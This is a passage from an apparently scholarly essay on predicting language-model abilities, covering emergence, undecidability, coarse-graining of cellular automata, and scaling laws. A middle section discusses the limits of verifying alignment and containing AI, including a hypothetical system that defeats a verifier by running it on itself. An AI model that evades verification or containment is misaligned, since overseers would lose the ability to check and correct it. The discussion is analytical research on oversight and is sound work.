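Defenders of computational emergence had already proposed relevant refinements. In 2008, Bedau specified that simulation is required only for an accurate and complete derivation. In Tabatabaei Ghomi's view, this amounts to accepting that everything is emergent. Huneman also requires the system to show stable regularities at a higher level, but Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that this still relies on irreducibility to make the lower level unpredictable. Hovda measures degrees of emergence by the amount of simulation needed, but concedes that this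 amount may depend on the formal language and on how one counts steps.

The objection that everything becomes emergent is weaker for digital systems. Rules 128 and 90 have exact shortcuts, and nobody has found one for rule 110, so a definition that requires perfect precision still distinguishes between them. A trained network is also digital, so it makes sense to ask whether its exact output has a shortcut. But forecasting how often a model will add correctly doesn't require its exact output, and the lack of a shortcut to that output wouldn't show whether such a forecast is possible.

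### Undecidable magnets

Gu and colleagues made a much stronger claim about the Ising lattice, a physical model first used to describe magnets. The lattice is a grid of spins, each 0 or 1, and its energy depends on how neighbouring spins compare and on any outside magnetic field. They asked whether anyone can use the interactions to derive the magnetisation, which is the proportion of spins that are 1, when the lattice has its lowest possible energy.

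Gu and colleagues designed blocks of spins that carry out logical operations. If a field fixes the spins on one edge of a block, the spins on the opposite edge give the result when the block is at its lowest energy. A lattice of such blocks can reproduce a cellular automaton, with each row of blocks as one step in time. They then made some blocks very large, so that nearly all the spins in each are 1 if the corresponding cell is alive and 0 if it is dead. The magnetisation therefore depends on how many cells are alive over the automaton's infinite history, which can depend on the result of a computation. Any method that could calculate the magnetisation of every such lattice could also be used to answer undecidable questions about Turing machines, so no such method exists.

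The result also implies that, for any given set of axioms, there is at least one lattice whose magnetisation nobody can prove from those axioms. Otherwise, a computer could find the answer for any lattice by going through all possible proofs. Gu and colleagues conclude that physicists may not be able to deduce some large-scale laws from the laws governing the parts, and may need experiments or simulations to find them.

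All of this requires an infinite lattice. A lattice of 10 by 10 spins has 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about forty trillion years to find the lowest-energy one. But it would finish, so the question is decidable. Palessandro (2026) makes a similar point in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* about systems that change over time. A finite deterministic system must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. Following it until then would show everything it will ever do, although this too may take far longer than anyone can wait.

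Gu and colleagues reply that physicists need infinite models to understand real materials. One example is the phase transition in which a magnet suddenly reverses as the outside field passes through zero. According to *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009), such jumps occur only in infinite systems, and in a large finite lattice the change is very steep but continuous. The infinite model is useful because the finite magnet behaves almost identically. Undecidability has no such approximate version, because a search through all the arrangements of a finite lattice always ends, however large the lattice is.

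Palessandro also shows that, in an infinite system, it can be undecidable which variables a forecaster will need. In the example, a controller copies bits one at a time from an endless hidden row into a single visible bit. To predict the next few visible values, a forecaster needs only the hidden bits that the controller is about to copy. If the controller copies them in order, we know beforehand that every bit will be needed at some point. If a universal computation chooses the bits, we can still work out which ones are needed at any given step, but no method can determine for every bit whether it will ever be needed. The two versions differ only in the rule for choosing bits.

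### Yampolskiy's argument about superintelligence

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims that people cannot "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a machine more intelligent than any person, even if they know its final goals. He cites Rice's theorem and Wolfram's computational irreducibility in support. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the machine's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the machine, contrary to the assumption.

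This reasoning fails for someone who has a copy of the machine. Anyone can predict the moves of a deterministic chess program by running a second copy, even if they can't play that well themselves. The proof also rules out only the ability to predict every decision. Even a beginner can often predict some of a grandmaster's moves, such as recapturing a piece.

Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can be better than chance and that overall outcomes are often predictable. The developers of the chess program Deep Blue knew that it would play to win without knowing which moves it would choose. The thesis is therefore compatible with useful forecasts of what a system will achieve. Yampolskiy also quotes Rahwan and Cebrian, who write that people cannot verify that code will always behave as desired "unless we execute the code, and observe its behavior", but executing the code gives no such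 guarantee, because nobody can observe its behaviour on every input.

### Whether alignment is undecidable

An AI system is aligned if it does what people intend. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) assume that a program can decide whether each output is acceptable for its input. Even then, Rice's theorem implies that no method can determine for every AI system whether all its outputs are acceptable. As with the halting problem, any proposed verifier would fail on a system that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts.

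Melo and colleagues also explain why this limit does not apply to an ordinary neural network. A network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of operations and stops. If its input is *L* bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and one could run the network on each and give the results to the judge. The question is therefore decidable, but testing every input is infeasible because even a 300-bit input, less than 40 characters of ordinary text, has about 10⁹⁰ possible values.

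An article in Scientific American argues from the scale of AI systems that aligning AI is "a fool's errand". But people can sometimes know what a network will do on every input without testing each one. Melo and colleagues describe a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. If its last operation always produces a number between 0 and 1, the network's output will be in that range for every possible picture. They also propose a filter that checks each output with a judge program and replaces any rejected output with a standard acceptable one. The main difficulty is writing the judge program, but the filtered system is then certain to produce only acceptable outputs, even if nobody can forecast what the network inside it will produce.

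Undecidability can return when a program runs a network in a loop. A language model produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, but its design doesn't guarantee that it ever will. Developers therefore set a maximum length. An agent, which calls the model repeatedly to carry out a task, needs its own limit. With these limits, the whole system always halts.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that halting solves less than it seems to. Checking a single finite system is possible in principle but can take impossibly long in the worst case. Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem also implies that no method can determine, for every safety property, whether it holds across all possible finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita thinks safety must be guaranteed this widely because a system that rewrites itself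 could take many forms. This result is a serious obstacle to certifying such a system once and for all, but much less of an obstacle to forecasting what one particular model will do. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that some safety properties may be easy to check.

Alfonseca and colleagues used Rice's theorem to argue that no general method can decide whether a machine is safely contained. Fox (2024) questions this use of the theorem in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, finding that it does not settle the matter for every trait, so a general method is not necessarily impossible.

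### Similar arguments about societies

Some arguments for unpredictability in principle don't use theorems about computation. Lohse (2026), in *Social emergence and unpredictability*, examines three such arguments about social systems and finds that none succeeds. All three resemble claims people make about neural networks.

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that an organisation's response to an event depends on internal structures, shaped by its history, that outsiders cannot know in enough detail to predict it. Lohse replies that researchers can make rough forecasts from typical organisational patterns without knowing what each member is thinking. A neural network's internal structure is also complicated and shaped by its history. But its developers can read every weight, even if they do not understand what the weights do together, and they too can look for patterns across many networks.

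Another argument for unpredictability is based on chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. For example, an East German spokesman's improvised answer at a press conference in November 1989 led to the opening of the Berlin Wall. Lohse objects that a striking story is not evidence of chaos in the technical sense, which requires a mathematical model of the system, and knows of no uncontroversial example in social science. There is better evidence that neural networks are sensitive to tiny differences, but this sensitivity alone does not make their abilities unpredictable.

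The remaining argument, Broad's case for strong emergence, relied mainly on the example of chemical compounds. Within a few years, quantum physics had begun to explain chemical bonds, and chemists can now predict many properties of new compounds at least approximately. Lohse takes this as a warning that an apparent limit in principle may only reflect what people do not yet know. The same could be true of abilities that nobody can currently derive from a network's data and design.

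Lohse also counts simulations as predictions. In Thomas Schelling's model of housing, two kinds of residents live on a grid, and each wants no more than, say, 70 percent of their neighbours to be of the other kind. The grid still ends up segregated. Nobody can deduce the pattern without working through the moves, but a computer can work through them long before real residents would have moved house. A full simulation of a training run would not finish before the run itself, so forecasters need a shortcut. The theorems show only that no single shortcut works for every question about every possible program. For one question about one finite system, such as whether a developer's next model will score above 80 percent on three-digit addition, they neither rule out nor guarantee an accurate shortcut.

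## How a coarser description can restore prediction

A forecaster who doesn't need every detail may find a shortcut even when there is no known shortcut to the exact result. Coarse-graining puts a system's states into groups, and sometimes the current group is enough to determine which group the system will be in later. The coarse description is then closed, meaning that its future can be computed from its present without the discarded detail.

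Most coarse descriptions are not closed. In the Game of Life, for example, one could track only the number of live cells. Three live cells in a row form a blinker, which has three live cells at every later step. Three live cells far apart all die at the next step. The count is three in both cases, so it does not determine the next count.

### The condition for a closed description

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for closed descriptions of the 256 simplest cellular automata in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) and, at greater length, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006). They divide the row into blocks of *N* neighbouring cells and replace each block with a single coarse cell. A function *P*, called the projection, gives the coarse value for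 each possible block. If *f* is the original rule and *a* is a row of cells, the description is closed when there is a coarse rule *g* such that

*P*(*f*ᵀ(*a*)) = *g*(*P*(*a*))

for every possible row *a*. On the left, someone runs the original rule for *T* steps and then coarse-grains the result. On the right, someone coarse-grains the starting row and then runs the coarse rule for one step. If the two always agree for one coarse step, they agree for any number, because each result is the starting row for the next step. Israeli and Goldenfeld set *T* equal to *N*. An influence travels at most one cell per step, so in *N* steps it gets no further than the next block, and the coarse rule needs only a block and its two neighbours. They ignore projections that give every block the same value, since these meet the condition but convey nothing.

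Their main example is rule 146, which produces random-looking patterns. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 if it and its neighbours are 111, 100 or 001, and 0 otherwise. The projection groups cells in threes and counts a block as 1 only if it is 111. Nine cells determine the middle block three steps later. The known stretch shrinks by one cell at each end per step, because the end cells depend on neighbours outside it.

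| Step | Starting from 111 111 111 | Starting from 110 111 111 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111111111 | 110111111 |
| 1 | 1111111 | 0001111 |
| 2 | 11111 | 01011 |
| 3 | 111 | 000 |

In the coarse description, 1 1 1 led to 1, and 0 1 1 led to 0. Rule 128 gives the same results, because it makes a cell 1 only if that cell and both its neighbours were 1.

A short argument covers all 512 possible starting patterns of nine cells. Suppose three neighbouring cells are all 1, and consider the three cells that produced the leftmost of them. If they were 100, the next overlapping triple began with 00 and must have been 001, but then the triple after that began with 01, which always gives 0. If they were 001, the next triple began with 01 and gave 0. They must therefore have been 111, so all five cells above the three were 1. By the same reasoning, those five came from seven 1s, and those seven from nine.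 A block is 111 after three steps only if all nine cells were 1 at the start, which is what rule 128 requires.

Blocks of two do not work with the corresponding projection, which counts a pair as 1 only if it is 11. After two steps, the middle pair of the starting pattern 10 00 01 is 11, while the middle pair of 00 00 00 is still 00. Both starting patterns project to 0 0 0, but their middle pairs project to different values two steps later, so no coarse rule could be right for both.

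With blocks of three, some forecasts about rule 146 need no simulation. A stretch of 900 cells that are all 1, with 0s on either side, makes 300 coarse cells. Rule 128 removes two of them per coarse step, so the stretch disappears at coarse step 150, which is step 450 of rule 146. Complicated patterns grow outside the stretch in the meantime, but they don't affect this forecast. Even when a coarse rule has no formula, running it takes a ninth of the work, because the coarse automaton has a third as many cells and a third as many steps.

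### Relevant and irrelevant detail

Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish between discarding irrelevant detail and discarding relevant detail. A detail is irrelevant if changing it makes no lasting difference to the original system. In rule 146, for instance, an observer can merge two pairs of the 64 possible six-cell blocks because the difference within each pair dies out after a few steps. With eleven cells, such merging eliminates 652 of the 2,048 blocks. The resulting automaton is more compact but just as complicated, because it keeps all the long-term behaviour of the original.

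Relevant detail affects the original system's future, but those effects never appear in the coarse description. Under rule 146, a row in which every cell is 0 never changes. In a row with a single 1, the 1 grows into a nested pattern of triangles, whose outermost 1s are 2,000 cells apart after 1,000 steps. This pattern never contains two neighbouring 1s, let alone three, so in the coarse description both rows consist of 0s forever. Discarding relevant detail allows a random-looking rule to have a simple coarse description.

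Another example is a chaotic system that can settle into either of two regions. Its exact path within a region depends on tiny differences in its starting state, so predicting that path requires almost all the detail of the starting state. Most of those differences can be ignored when predicting only which region the system will settle into. Likewise, the seed of a training run may matter for predicting a network's exact weights but not for predicting its skill at addition.

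Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the choice of description is partly subjective. The rule determines which closed descriptions exist, and people choose among them according to their interests. In Rule 184, a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road, each 1 is a car that moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty and otherwise waits. A traffic planner has less need than a driver to follow individual cars, and can replace each pair of cells with the number of cars in it (0, 1 or 2). The resulting description is closed and still shows empty road, free-flowing traffic and jams.

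### How many automata have a closed description

Israeli and Goldenfeld found closed descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. The sixteen exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants, which result from swapping left with right or 0 with 1. They did not know whether these rules have no closed description or whether a larger search would find one. Twelve of the sixteen look random. The other four, rule 154 and its variants, are in the class of rules that settle into repeating or nested patterns, so a simple appearance does not guarantee that a closed description is easy to find.

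Rule 110 is among the 240, even though it is universal, as Cook proved in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*. No seven cells produce 01010 at the next step, so this block can appear only in the starting row. If the projection maps 01010 to 1 and every other block of five cells to 0, the coarse description is all 0s from the first coarse step onwards. Rule 110 then reduces to rule 0, which turns every cell to 0 in one step. This forecast is correct even though rule 110's long-term behaviour is undecidable, but it rules out only the block 01010 after the starting row.

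Any rule that cannot produce some block has a coarse description of this trivial kind. All but 30 of the 256 rules have such a block, which makes the total of 240 less impressive. The sixteen unsolved rules are all among these 30 exceptions. Rule 30, for example, can produce any block. Changing a cell's left neighbour always changes the cell's next state, so one can choose the cells of the previous row one at a time, from right to left, to produce the block. The other fourteen exceptions have closed descriptions that are not trivial in this way. For rule 90, an observer can replace each pair of cells with 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and with 0 otherwise, and the resulting coarse cells also follow rule 90.

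Later searches have not settled the sixteen cases. There are 2 to the power 2ᴺ ways to project blocks of *N* cells onto 0 and 1, which is 65,536 for blocks of four and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. Israeli and Goldenfeld had searched exhaustively only up to blocks of four. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, built up each projection one block at a time and abandoned it as soon as it violated the condition. This let them finish the search up to blocks of seven on a laptop. They found 56 new reductions of one elementary rule to another, all with blocks of five or six, but none for the sixteen rules. They leave open whether those rules have a closed description at all, and note that nobody has a general method for proving that no reduction exists at any block size.

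Larger blocks may bring more successes, since Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata*, found that the share of elementary rules with a coarse description increases strongly with block size. Israeli and Goldenfeld attribute such results to the shortness of the rules. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules have a closed description with two values, compared with roughly one in 16 million automata whose rules for four-valued cells are chosen at random. The table for a large block is enormous, but all of it follows from the eight entries of the original rule, so it contains many regularities that a projection can use. Israeli and Goldenfeld also generated random automata from short recipes, and almost all of those with the shortest recipes for their size had a closed description. This was still true when the projection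 had to map half the values to 0 and half to 1, which excludes the trivial reductions to rule 0. They regard this as strong evidence but have no proof. Their explanation gives little reason to expect the same of a trained neural network, because its billions of separately adjusted weights do not resemble a short rule.

Exact coarse descriptions are much rarer among the automata in *Renormalisation of Quantum Cellular Automata* (2024), which are one-dimensional and have a quantum bit in each cell. With blocks of two cells and two time steps, the only ones with such a description are those in which information stays in place or moves rigidly. This may be because such small blocks leave very little choice about what to discard.

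A universal automaton can also have a coarse description that is not trivial. Israeli and Goldenfeld constructed one in which each cell contains a letter, which follows rule 110, and a digit, which follows rule 128. Anyone who ignores the letters can predict the digits with a formula. This example is artificial, since the letters and digits never interact. In a better example, they took a universal automaton with fourteen possible values per cell, designed by Albert and Culik, and filled in the unspecified parts of its rule so that cells keep their values in those cases. Grouping the cells into blocks of two reduces it to an automaton with four values in which nothing changes. This coarse description correctly predicts where three types of permanent structure will be and omits everything more complicated.

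### Degrees of freedom and effective theories

Jessica Wilson objected that Bedau had identified only a limit on what we can work out. Her own account of weak emergence is much closer to coarse-graining and is based on degrees of freedom, the independent quantities needed to specify a system's state for the purposes of the laws that govern it. A particle moving freely in space needs three numbers for its position, whereas a bead on a straight wire needs only one. When particles form a larger object, the laws governing that object may not include some of the particles' degrees of freedom. For example, an electron's spin affects how an atom behaves, but the laws of a billiard ball's motion don't include it. Wilson calls an object weakly emergent if its behaviour depends on only some of its parts' degrees of freedom. She regards such an object as distinct from its parts, even though it consists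 of nothing else.

Weak emergence in Wilson's sense is nearly the reverse of weak emergence in Bedau's, in which a derivation has to simulate all the detail. For Wilson, much of the detail makes no difference that matters, which helps a forecaster. A billiard ball's path, for example, can be weakly emergent in Wilson's sense and still be easy to calculate.

Physicists call a law an effective theory if it is stated in coarse variables and holds within a limited range, whatever the finer detail. The equations of fluid flow are an example. They apply to both water and air, although the molecules are very different, but they fail in a gas so thin that molecules travel a long way between collisions. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that following every molecule in one material would not explain why very different materials can obey the same coarse law, because an explanation has to show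 why the differences between them don't matter.

Jeremy Butterfield argued in *Less is Different* (2011) that behaviour can be emergent, meaning novel and robust, and still be derived from the parts. One of his examples is a roulette wheel with alternating red and black sectors. As the number of sectors increases, the probability of red approaches one half for any smooth distribution of stopping points, so a forecaster can estimate it without knowing how the croupier spins the wheel.

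The exact distribution of stopping points has little effect on the forecast when the sectors are narrow. Suppose the wheel is heavily biased, so that the probability density of its stopping point rises linearly from zero at the start of the circle to a maximum at the end. If there are *n* red sectors, each followed by a black one of the same size, the probability of red is 1/2 − 1/(4*n*). With one sector of each colour it is only 25 percent, but with eighteen of each, as on a real wheel, it is 48.6 percent, so the forecast of one half is nearly right despite the bias. The forecast would fail if a croupier could aim at a single sector, because the distribution would then not be smooth on the scale of the sectors.

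Unlike the coarse forecast for rule 146, the one for the roulette wheel is only approximate. But its error is known, and adding sectors can make the error as small as we like. Most effective theories are also approximate, and their usefulness depends on knowing how large the error is and where the theory stops being valid.

### Closure in systems that involve chance

Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition applies to deterministic rules. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to systems that change partly at random. It compares a closed coarse description to software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the new value of c depends on the values of a and b but not on what individual electrons in the chip are doing.

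They define three types of closure. A coarse process is informationally closed if its future can be predicted as well from its own past as from the complete past of the underlying system.

A coarse process is causally closed if every difference in the system's past that matters for the coarse future is visible at the coarse level. More precisely, the system's detailed histories can be grouped by the probabilities they give for the coarse future, and the coarse histories can be grouped in the same way. The process is causally closed if the two sets of groups match one to one. Controlling the coarse process then doesn't require attending to finer detail. Rosas and colleagues add that this guarantee about control holds only if the observer has measured the whole system. Otherwise, the groups are just the best available basis for prediction.

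Computational closure is defined using the simplest machine that would reproduce a process, where the machine's states are the groups of histories just described. A coarse process is computationally closed if its machine can be made by merging states in the underlying system's machine. Theorists can then obtain the coarse theory by simplifying the detailed one. Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. They also prove that either one implies computational closure if the coarse state depends only on the system's present state, but that computational closure does not imply either of them.

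One way to check for closure is to test for a property called lumpability. It applies to Markov chains, which are processes in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. A Markov chain is lumpable if it remains a Markov chain after some of its states are merged. Rosas and colleagues illustrate this with the Ehrenfest model of a gas in two connected chambers, and two molecules are enough to show how it works. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with a probability of one half. There are four detailed states, since each molecule can be in the left chamber (L) or the right one (R). The coarse description is the number of molecules on the left.

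| Current state | Probability of 0 on the left next | Probability of 1 | Probability of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| LR | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| RL | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| RR | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

LR and RL both have one molecule on the left, and their rows are identical. A forecaster therefore needs to know only the number of molecules on the left to predict how that number will change as well as possible.

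Other ways of merging the states fail. Suppose an observer records only whether both molecules are on the left. The states LR and RR then belong to the same group, but the probability that both molecules will be on the left next is 1/4 from LR and zero from RR. Closure can also fail if the parts change. If the second molecule moves with a probability of only 1/4 when selected, the probability that both will be on the left next is 1/8 from LR and 1/4 from RL, so the forecaster needs to know which molecule is on the left.

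The advantage grows rapidly with the number of molecules. Forty molecules have about a trillion possible arrangements but only 41 possible counts. The average count's distance from 20 shrinks by 2.5 percent per step, so if all forty molecules start on the left, about 21.6 will be there on average after 100 steps. Nobody can predict the exact count, because the moves are random, and even knowing every molecule's starting position would not improve the forecast.

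The Ehrenfest gas is strongly lumpable, so the count is a closed description whatever the starting probabilities. A weakly lumpable process has this property only for certain starting probabilities. Rosas and colleagues show that strong lumpability guarantees informational and causal closure, whereas weak lumpability may give only computational closure, which a disturbance can destroy. Forecasts based on a weakly lumpable description can therefore fail when conditions change, even if the description has worked perfectly so far.

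One of their examples is the Hopfield network, a simple neural-network model of memory in which each neuron is either on or off. A formula, rather than gradual training, sets the strength of every connection from the few patterns that the network is to store. When the network starts from a damaged version of a pattern, its neurons tend to change until the pattern is complete. Rosas and colleagues describe the network's state by how closely it resembles each stored pattern. The input to every neuron depends only on these resemblances, so they form a closed description. For a network with 1,000 neurons and five stored patterns, this description needs five numbers instead of 1,000.

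This result comes from component analysis, since it can be derived from the formula for the connections without running the network. But the derivation is possible only because someone chose the patterns and the formula. A language model's weights come from training, and nobody has a similar formula relating them to a few known patterns. Rosas and colleagues cite deep learning as a dramatic example of how a full description of the parts may not help anyone find the right coarse level.

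### When a coarse description does not help

A coarse description can be closed and still be nearly useless. Rosas and colleagues point out that a component of pure random noise counts as informationally closed, because nothing in the system helps to predict it. Another of their examples is rule 150 on a ring of cells, where each new cell is 1 if an odd number of the three cells above it are 1. Whether the total number of 1s on the ring is even or odd never changes. This can be predicted exactly, but on a ring of 100 cells it supplies only one of the 100 bits needed to specify the state.

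The reduction of rule 146 to rule 128 has a similar weakness. If the starting row is random, the probability that a coarse cell is 1 is 1/8 at the start, 1/512 after one coarse step and 1/32,768 after two. Within a few steps, the coarse description is almost all 0s, while rule 146 continues to produce complicated patterns. Rule 128 accurately predicts the way long stretches of 1s shrink, but it gives little information about anything else.

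Weeks, Polack and Stepney (2008) found in *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata* that approximate descriptions can be more informative than exact ones. Rule 186 produces triangles that soon disappear and diagonal lines that last. When its cells are grouped in blocks of two, it can be reduced exactly to rule 128, but this captures only the triangles. An approximate reduction to rule 170, under which every cell copies its right-hand neighbour, is sometimes wrong about individual blocks but captures the diagonal lines.

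They measured this difference for rule 162, which behaves similarly, using mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the coarse state provides about the detailed one. Each stretch of six cells contained about 4.3 bits in total.

| Coarse rule for rule 162 | Always correct? | Bits provided at coarse step 4 | Bits provided at coarse step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 128 | Yes | 0.28 | 0.09 |
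| Rule 170 | No | 1.88 | 1.83 |

The approximate rule provided about twenty times as much information as the exact one by step 10. Weeks and colleagues conclude that finding a valid coarse description is much easier than finding a good one. A forecaster who insists on exactness can end up with perfect predictions of something uninteresting.

Even a good coarse description may leave out what someone wants to know. A closed description of a language model's average arithmetic score would not show whether the model can add 347 and 285, and there may be no closed description of that individual answer. For each question, we therefore have to test which details can be discarded.

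A forecaster still has to find the coarse description in time. Israeli and Goldenfeld have no method for deriving the right projection from a rule, so they propose a block size and a projection and check whether the condition holds. The check requires running the automaton for only *N* steps on every possible stretch of 3*N* cells. For rule 146, that means running 512 stretches of nine cells for three steps, and the result applies to rows of any length for any amount of time. The forecaster can therefore establish the coarse law without first running the system they want to predict.

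Checking only some of the cases is much less reliable. For blocks of two, Weeks and colleagues tested projections on a starting row of 384 cells that contained every possible case, and found 182 coarse rules that always hold. With a row of only six cells, they found 322, including all 182. The other 140 fit the short row but fail for some other starting row. Some of them were still good approximations, but an observer who had seen only the short row could not have told which of the 322 rules were exact.

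Israeli and Goldenfeld could do a complete check because each cell responds only to its neighbours, so a short stretch of cells contains everything that determines its own near future. Nobody can test a small piece of a neural network separately in this way, because the network's weights affect one another during training. Rosas and colleagues also acknowledge that their machines are difficult to estimate from data for large systems. Forecasters of language models therefore start from coarse variables that have behaved regularly in networks already trained, such as the pretraining loss, and have to find out how far that regularity extends.

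## Loss and capability indices as coarse descriptions of language models

A language model can have many billions of weights, but developers usually forecast its progress from a few coarse quantities: its size, the amount of training text, the computing power and the pretraining loss. The loss is the most promising of these because it falls smoothly and developers already measure it throughout training. It is useful for forecasting abilities only if forecasters can compute a future model's loss without that model's weights, as in any closed description, and if the loss largely determines what the model can do. The evidence for the first condition is much better than for the second.

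### A formula for the loss

The most widely used scaling law is

*L*(*p*, *d*) = *ε* + *ζ*/*p*^*ι* + *η*/*d*^*κ*

where *L* is the loss, *p* is the number of parameters and *d* is the amount of training text, which developers count in tokens (words or pieces of words). The constant *ε* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers train a range of small models and choose the five constants that best fit the results.

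As a made-up example of the extrapolation, suppose that *ε* is 2, both exponents are 1/3, and the size and data terms are each 1.6 for a model with 4 million parameters. The cube root of 8 is 2, so making the model eight times larger halves the size term, and using eight times as much data halves the data term. The computing power needed is proportional to *p* times *d*, so doing both multiplies it by 64.

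| Parameters | Data | Computing power | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 32 million | 8 | 64 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| 256 million | 64 | 4,096 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 2,048 million | 512 | 262,144 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

A developer who had trained only the first three models could predict a loss of 2.4 for the fourth, using about a sixtieth of the computing power needed to train it. More generally, if developers divide computing power *c* between model size and data to minimize loss, the reducible loss *L* − *ε* is proportional to *c* to the power −*ικ*/(*ι* + *κ*). In this example, the exponent is −1/6, so using 64 times the computing power halves the reducible loss.

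The loss alone is not a closed description. With unlimited data, the 4-million-parameter model would reach a loss of 3.6, the same as the 32-million-parameter model in the table. The smaller model could not improve further, but more data could lower the larger model's loss to 2.8. To predict future loss, a forecaster also needs to know the model's size and the amount of data.

### Fitting the formula to very small models

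Scaling laws had a poor reputation at small scales. The two most influential studies disagreed about whether developers should increase model size much faster than data or at the same rate, and a later survey found that laws fitted to models of 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, traced the problem mainly to hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as how far each step moves the weights. Poorly chosen hyperparameters raise the loss.

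They fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested its predictions on models of up to 268 million. With four combinations of settings per size, no law was visible, and 16 were still too few for a reliable estimate. With 64, the law was clear, but its predictions became accurate only with 256. Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable law. Reducing the step size towards the end of training cut the squared error of the predictions by 98 percent, but the law was recognisable without this reduction.

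Small models need so much tuning because few combinations of settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. If someone tries four combinations at random, the chance that at least one is this good is about 28 percent for the smaller model and 73 percent for the larger. Trying 256 combinations at the smallest size still takes little compute, since a single run with a billion parameters uses as much as 65,536 runs with 4 million. Earlier attempts failed to find the regularity because they tuned the models too little.

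Long extrapolations remain unreliable even with good tuning. Lourie and colleagues made several independent fits, each from 128 runs at four sizes between 4 and 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. In the made-up example, suppose someone measures the third model's loss as 2.85 instead of 2.80, and fits a curve in which the reducible loss shrinks by the same factor at each row. The error of 0.05 doubles in the prediction for the fourth model, which becomes 2.50 instead of 2.40, and nearly quadruples in the estimated irreducible loss, which becomes 2.19 instead of 2.

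Such errors can change a practical conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs, one that rescales the numbers before each layer's main calculation and one that rescales them afterwards. When they fitted a separate irreducible loss for each design, rescaling afterwards appeared to become better at sizes larger than any they had tested. When they assumed that both designs had the same irreducible loss, rescaling beforehand remained better. They preferred rescaling beforehand, partly because it did better at the sizes they had measured.

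### Whether models with equal loss have equal abilities

Developers care about the loss mostly because they expect it to indicate what a model can do. Lourie and colleagues use the term perplexity-capability correspondence for the finding that models with the same training data and the same loss have nearly the same abilities. (Perplexity is the loss on a different scale.) Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence in *LLMs on the Line*, which compares more than 6,000 checkpoints. They plotted each checkpoint's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions, then changed one aspect of training at a time to see whether the curve moved.

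Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, or the architecture usually made little difference. Model size, the length of text the model reads at once, and the settings of the training rule had almost no effect. The small effect of architecture is surprising because the comparison included transformers such as Llama and a very different design called Mamba. The following models all have about 420 million parameters and had been trained on about 8 billion tokens each.

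| Model | Training data | Average loss on general text | Average loss on test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |

FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and C4 is a more general one. The two Llama models have the same average loss on general text, but their losses on test answers differ by 0.74. Most of that difference comes from MMLU, a test made up of exam questions. Changing the architecture while keeping the training data the same makes a difference of at most 0.16.

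We can therefore read the loss as screening off architecture and size, meaning that someone who knows the training data and the loss learns little more about a model's performance from its architecture or number of parameters. This resembles the gas in two chambers, where knowing the number of molecules on the left made it unnecessary to know which molecules they were.

But the experiments measured the loss on correct answers, which can improve without the model getting any more answers right. On one science test, Mamba's loss followed the curve as well as on other tests, but its accuracy never rose above chance. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On twelve tests, the scores of all three sizes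 fell on the same curve when plotted against the loss. Published results for Llama models of 7 to 65 billion parameters mostly did too, although early in its training the largest did worse than smaller models at the same loss.

Models with almost equal loss can perform differently on other tasks, as Liu, Xie and colleagues showed in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022). They generated artificial text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, and trained models to fill in missing words until they came very close to it. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to see how useful these were for another task. At almost the same loss, larger models did better than smaller ones by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Accuracy also kept rising after the loss had stopped falling.

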